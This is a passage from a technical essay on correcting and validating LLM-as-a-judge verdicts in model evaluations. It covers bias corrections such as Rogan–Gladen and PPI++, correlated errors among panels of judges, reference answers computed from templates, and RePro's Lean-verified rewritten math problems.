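Applying the same correction to both models can't change which one has the higher share of failures. It only enlarges the difference between their raw shares, whether that difference is real or comes from the judge. In a cascade, the models' ranking by total failures can still change, because the first stage flags a different number of cases for each model.

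*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can fail with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions were used for calibration. The shared correction used only labels for Qwen's answers, while PPI++ split the same total number of labels between the two models. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

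| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Mistral Large had wrongly rejected 25 percent of Gemma's right answers and only 1 percent of Qwen's. Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful because J was only 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference.

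Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each target model and checking whether the difference between the estimates could be zero. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out a shared correction. But a shared correction can still do harm when the interval for the difference includes zero. This happened in mathematics, where the shared correction nearly doubled an error in the raw comparison. In simulations with a weak judge (J = 0.3 for one model), the shared correction did worse than no correction once the J values differed by 0.3.

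A judge with a reference answer has an easier task than these judges had, so its J should be higher and the stretching smaller. Its error rates can still vary with the target model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy on responses to unaltered requests was 45 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for a larger Gemma model, although half of each model's responses were harmful.

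Labelling each version separately is therefore safer for a comparison, though the result may be inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two versions of a test separately and obtained an interval for their difference from −0.146 to +0.197. More labels would narrow the interval, but according to the paper, the correction would still assume that error rates from the 288 audited cases apply to the 300 target cases.

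### Multiplying by precision

The simplest correction, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses, multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the example of 1,000 problems, 74 confirmed failures times a precision of about 75 percent gives 55 that are real. This count leaves out the three real failures that the judge rejected and the two that the first stage passed.

That is enough if the evaluator only wants to claim that the attack produced at least a certain number of real failures, or if labels show that the rejected and passed cases contain almost none. But the precision must be measured in the same evaluation. For the more robust target model described earlier, the judge confirmed 38 failures, of which 18 were real. Multiplying 38 by the weaker model's precision would give 28. The Rogan–Gladen estimator works well here if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.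 It correctly estimates that 19 of the robust model's 117 flagged cases are real failures.

With labels from the rejected and passed groups, the multiplication can give a complete estimate. Multiplying each group's size by its share of real failures and adding the results gives 55 + 3 + 2 = 60. For the cases that the judge examines, this method is nearly the same as PPI++. Chen and colleagues prove that with the best λ and a large random sample, PPI++ is equivalent to averaging the shares of real failures among confirmed and rejected cases, weighted by group size.

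### What to report

A report should state the uncorrected rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and how the evaluator chose the cases to label. Readers who distrust the published error rates can then apply others to the uncorrected rate. For the same reason, the report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity as counts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a judge to decide whether two peer-review comments make the same point, gives them as 61 of 70 and 91 of 94. It computes its intervals by resampling whole papers rather than single pairs of comments, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. An adversarial evaluation with several attempts per question should likewise resample whole questions.

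The report should also say whether target models shared the same labels, and confirm that nobody used the labelled cases to improve the judge's instructions. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments of this kind make the judge look better on those cases than it is on the rest. The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference between conditions about 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

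Finally, the interval needs a description of the problems it covers. Suppose the evaluator in the example labels random samples and finds 37 real failures among 50 confirmed cases, two among 50 rejected ones and one among 300 passed ones. The uncorrected rate is 7.4 percent and the corrected rate is 6.1 percent. The interval is roughly 5.3 to 6.8 percent for these 1,000 problems, but 4.4 to 7.7 percent for problems of this kind in general.

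## Several judges, computed answers and formal proofs

A labelled sample can correct the failure rate, but each verdict still depends on one judge. An evaluator can reduce this dependence by using several judges. The evaluator can also establish the reference answer with a program or a formal proof instead of a judge's opinion.

### A check by five judges

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made five variants of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. Four variants only rename the variables. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. For example, a problem about the best shape for a buoy with two cones becomes one about a buoy with one cone.

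OpenAI's o3 wrote the fifth variant, with a new proof and answer, and also judged it:

1. Five separate calls to o3 receive the original problem and solution, the plan, the new problem and the new proof. Each call accepts or rejects the variant.
2. If any call rejects it, the program applies a correction that o3 suggests and starts another round.
3. The variant passes after two unanimous rounds in a row, with a limit of 15 rounds.

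This takes at least ten calls per variant. Of the 1,051 variants, 987 passed without a correction and the other 64 passed after one or more, so the check discarded none.

Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed variant has at most about a 1 in 7 trillion chance of passing. They assume that each call wrongly accepts a flawed variant 4 percent of the time. To pass, the variant must be wrongly accepted by all ten calls in two consecutive rounds. There are 14 pairs of consecutive rounds in 15 rounds, so the probability is at most 14 × 0.04¹⁰.

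The 4 percent comes from an audit of 25 rejected variants, which found one wrong rejection. But the error in the formula is wrongly accepting a flawed variant. The calculation also assumes independent errors, although all ten verdicts come from o3, which wrote the variant. If o3 misses the same 4 percent of flawed variants on every call, ten calls together still miss 4 percent. The correction loop adds to the risk because it keeps changing a rejected variant until o3 accepts it.

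A manual audit of a tenth of the accepted variants provides better evidence. It found no substantive errors in about 105 variants, which makes a faulty share above 3 percent unlikely. That is far weaker than the calculated guarantee, but it is enough to support the main result. As a target model, o3 solved 51.5 percent of the original problems and 38.6 percent of these variants. If 3 percent of the variants were faulty, they could explain only about three points of that 12.9-point drop.

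### Majority and unanimous votes

In the earlier example, the first stage flagged 58 real failures and 94 other cases, and the judge confirmed 95 percent of the real failures and 20 percent of the other cases. The table shows the results with three such judges. In the second row, their errors are independent. In the third, 75 of the 94 cases are hard and the rest are easy. Each judge wrongly confirms 60 percent of the hard cases and 10 percent of the easy ones.

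| | One judge | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures confirmed, of 58 | 55 | 58 | 50 |
| False confirmations, independent errors | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| False confirmations, mostly hard cases | 47 | 49 | 16 |

A majority vote halves the false confirmations and loses almost no real failures if the judges' errors are independent. It makes the result slightly worse if most cases are hard, because when each judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. If each vote is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is greater than p only if p is above one half. A unanimous vote removes false confirmations in both situations but loses about one real failure in seven.

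Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, observed the same effect when one model voted repeatedly. Their judges decided whether a research report or a coding agent's record of its actions met a written requirement. On the coding records, gpt-oss-120b was wrong more often than right for a fifth of the requirements, and its accuracy on these fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with a majority vote of five. Its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. The other five models gained between 0.6 and 4 points from nine votes, mostly from the first three to five.

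Majority votes seem to help very little in judging mathematical proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that all had critical errors and accepted 7 of them. Neither taking the majority of five judgements nor including a correct solution in the prompt solved the problem.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, also found that taking a majority vote changed almost nothing, so they rejected a proof if any check found an error. In their best version, the model checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters. The published scores imply that GPT-5 mini caught 68 percent of flawed proofs with a single check and 84 percent with this method, while the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92 to 86 percent. Part of that drop comes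 from mistakes in the human labels. In 9 of 20 proofs that GPT-5 rejected against the human label, it had found a critical error that the annotators had missed.

Requiring all judges to approve works well for checking that inputs are valid, because an evaluator who rejects a sound input can usually write another. It works less well for confirming the target model's errors, because each real failure the judges reject lowers the reported failure rate.

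### How often judges share their errors

Peng and colleagues also compared the errors of three leading judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding records. They conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the requirement.

But judges with low overlap can still make correlated errors. The paper doesn't define overlap, but it usually means the percentage of all errors made by either judge that both make. With error rates of roughly 5 to 9 percent on research reports, independent judges would overlap by about 4 percent, so 16.1 percent is about four times the chance level. On the coding records, the overlap is about three times the chance level. Both figures correspond to an error correlation of roughly 0.2.

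Other studies find more shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper converts a correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

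n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The result is 1.4 for these three judges and would be 2.1 if the correlation were 0.2. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, not how accurate the majority vote is.

Wrong labels may account for part of the 0.56 correlation, because when a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to make the same error. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 5 percent of cases, the measured correlation would be about 0.33.

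*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reduced this problem by using the majority label of 100 people for each case. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a judge does when it checks whether two questions are equivalent. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from independent votes. Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, so agreement should be more reliable on clearer questions.

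The best single judge in Kohli's study was about as accurate as the panel on one dataset (71.8 against 72.0 percent) and better on two others. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of multiple-choice legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

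Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, as do more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that, among leading models, coming from different companies made almost no difference to shared errors. Leading and weaker models shared far fewer errors with each other (a correlation of 0.07), and adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three leading judges from different companies reached 93.3 percent on their own, so the weaker judges' independence didn't make up for their lower accuracy.

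An evaluator can run the whole panel on the calibration sample and treat its vote as the verdict of one judge. The measured sensitivity and specificity then include the effect of errors the judges share, and the corrections for a single judge apply unchanged. The evaluator can also use the sample to check whether the panel's best member would have done as well alone, at a fraction of the cost.

### Answers computed from a template

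When an alteration changes only the numbers, a program can compute the new reference answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) uses 100 templates made from GSM8K problems. According to *LPDS* (2026), which builds on these templates, each one contains the variables, the constraints on their values and a step-by-step solution.

CatAttack's coin problem would make a simple template. If the first m of n flips are heads, the probability of at least k heads in total is

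[C(n − m, k − m) + … + C(n − m, n − m)] / 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b of a flips, and k is greater than m. With n = 12, m = 2 and k = 10, the program returns 7/128. With k = 9, it returns 11/64. A judge that remembers 7/128 can't affect the reference, though it can still misjudge the target model's answer if the evaluator lets it overrule the program.

The reference answer is correct for every permitted set of numbers if the program is correct and the constraints exclude unsuitable values, but those constraints can be hard to find. In CatAttack's triangle problem, where AB = 86 and AC = 97, BC has to be 61. If AC becomes 98, the product CX × BC is 98² − 86² = 2,208, and BC has five possible values (48, 69, 92, 96 and 138).

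*VarBench* (2024) automates the work by having a language model extract the variables and write the solution program. All the models it tested did worse on GSM8K problems with new values, and one small model's accuracy fell from 33.4 to 14.4 percent. But *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of fault in the programs and problems generated in its own run of the method. Some programs crashed, others ran normally but returned a wrong answer, and some problems had a false premise. One problem asked how many hours there are in a week of eight days, and a program would simply return 192.

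Running each program on the original numbers and comparing the result with the original answer catches many wrong programs, but it doesn't catch a missing constraint. A person therefore still has to check each template, though only once, however many variants it produces.

Many alterations don't fit a template. A program can recompute an answer, but it can't tell whether a free rewording still asks the same question or whether an added sentence has become a condition of the problem. For CatAttack's shop problem, it would return $4,000 with or without the advice to save 20 percent. Problems that ask for a proof have no answer to compute, and Hao and colleagues say these make up 76 percent of their Putnam collection. They note that an earlier benchmark, Putnam-AXIOM, has templates for only 100 of its 522 Putnam problems.

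Even mechanical renaming, which should preserve the answer by construction, needs checking. In a later experiment, Hao and colleagues renamed the variables in models' solutions, and replacing a parameter called *a* also replaced the English article "a".

### RePro, step by step

*RePro* uses formal proofs to establish the reference answers of rewritten problems. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the author of a proof is. The procedure has five steps:

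1. **Rewrite.** Qwen3-Max, a large language model, changes the numbers, conditions or story of a problem without solving it.
2. **Screen.** The same model solves the new problem and rejects it if it is ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic.
3. **Translate.** A smaller model writes the problem as a Lean statement that includes a proposed answer. Qwen3-Max then compares the statement with the wording three times, and all three verdicts have to be "consistent".
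4. **Prove.** Another small model has up to three attempts to write a proof, which Lean checks. If the proposed answer is wrong, the statement is false and no proof exists.
5. **Match the answer.** A language model copies the answer from the proof without calculating or simplifying anything, then checks that it is the quantity the problem asks for.

For example, one rewritten problem is to find the cost per sheet of four sketchbooks that have 80 sheets each and cost $16 in total. The Lean statement is that (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5, so the answer is 5 cents. A successful rewrite takes at least nine calls to language models.

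Zhou and colleagues compared the result with VarBench and with Auto-Dataset and ITD, two methods in which a language model rewrites the problems. MATH is a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Correct references, GSM8K | Correct references, MATH | Problems rewritten, GSM8K | Problems rewritten, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
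| ITD | 89.1 | 81.2 | 100 | 100 |
| VarBench | 95.1 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| RePro | 100 | 100 | 88.3 | 59.2 |

Wrong references at these rates would cause a large share of a strong target model's apparent failures. Suppose the model solves 95 percent of the rewritten problems. If 20 percent of the references are wrong, about 24 percent of its answers will not match the reference, but only 4 percent of its answers will be wrong where the reference is correct. Even if only 5 percent of the references are wrong, about half of the mismatches will be false failures.

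RePro's 100 percent is partly true by definition, because the paper counts a reference answer as correct only if it has a verified proof that matches the question. The independent evidence is a human audit of 600 problems from each method. The auditors saw only the original problem, the rewritten problem and the reference answer. They found no fault in any of RePro's 600, so its true error rate is probably below about 0.5 percent. They also agreed with the automatic verdicts on all 1,800 problems from the other methods. This perfect agreement is surprising, because annotators in other studies often disagree about whether a question is clear.

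RePro discards many problems, especially hard ones. It kept 92 percent of MATH problems at the easiest level, 34 percent at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from AIME 2025. A failure rate measured on the remaining problems therefore applies to an easier set than the original, unless the evaluator weights the difficulty levels to match the original mix.

These losses depend heavily on the models. Replacing Qwen3-Max with an eight-billion-parameter model reduced the share of GSM8K problems that RePro kept from 88 to 59 percent. With one attempt at each proof instead of three, RePro kept 76 percent of GSM8K problems and 50 percent of MATH problems. Zhou and colleagues expect stronger provers to keep more problems. The three they compared had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the zero on AIME does not show a limit of the method.

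### What the proof doesn't cover

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means the same as the English problem, because it doesn't process the English. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the comparison in the third step as a cautious filter, not a proof of equivalence.

One of RePro's examples shows how an incomplete translation could let a wrong answer through. Two square plots measure 1,873 metres on each side. The sides of one grow by y metres and the sides of the other shrink by y metres, and the task is to find the smallest y that makes the difference in area at least as large as an original plot. The difference is 4 × 1,873 × y, so the answer is 1,873/4. RePro's statement correctly says both that this value works and that no smaller positive value does. If the translation had omitted the second part, Lean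 would have accepted a proof that y = 1,000 works, and a language model would have had to detect that this answers a different question.

The three comparisons come from the same model at temperature 0, so they provide little more protection than one would. A stronger prover wouldn't help, because it can prove a mistranslated statement as easily as a faithful one.

A proof also can't establish how people will read a distractor. Someone who translates the shop problem into Lean has to decide whether the savings advice belongs in the formal statement. Lean can verify $4,625 if they include it and $4,000 if they leave it out.

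A person can do the remaining check on a sample, because the Lean statements that Zhou and colleagues print are only a few lines long. Someone who knows Lean can compare them with the original wording without reading the proofs. An evaluator can add this comparison to the calibration sample and estimate how often the translation is wrong.
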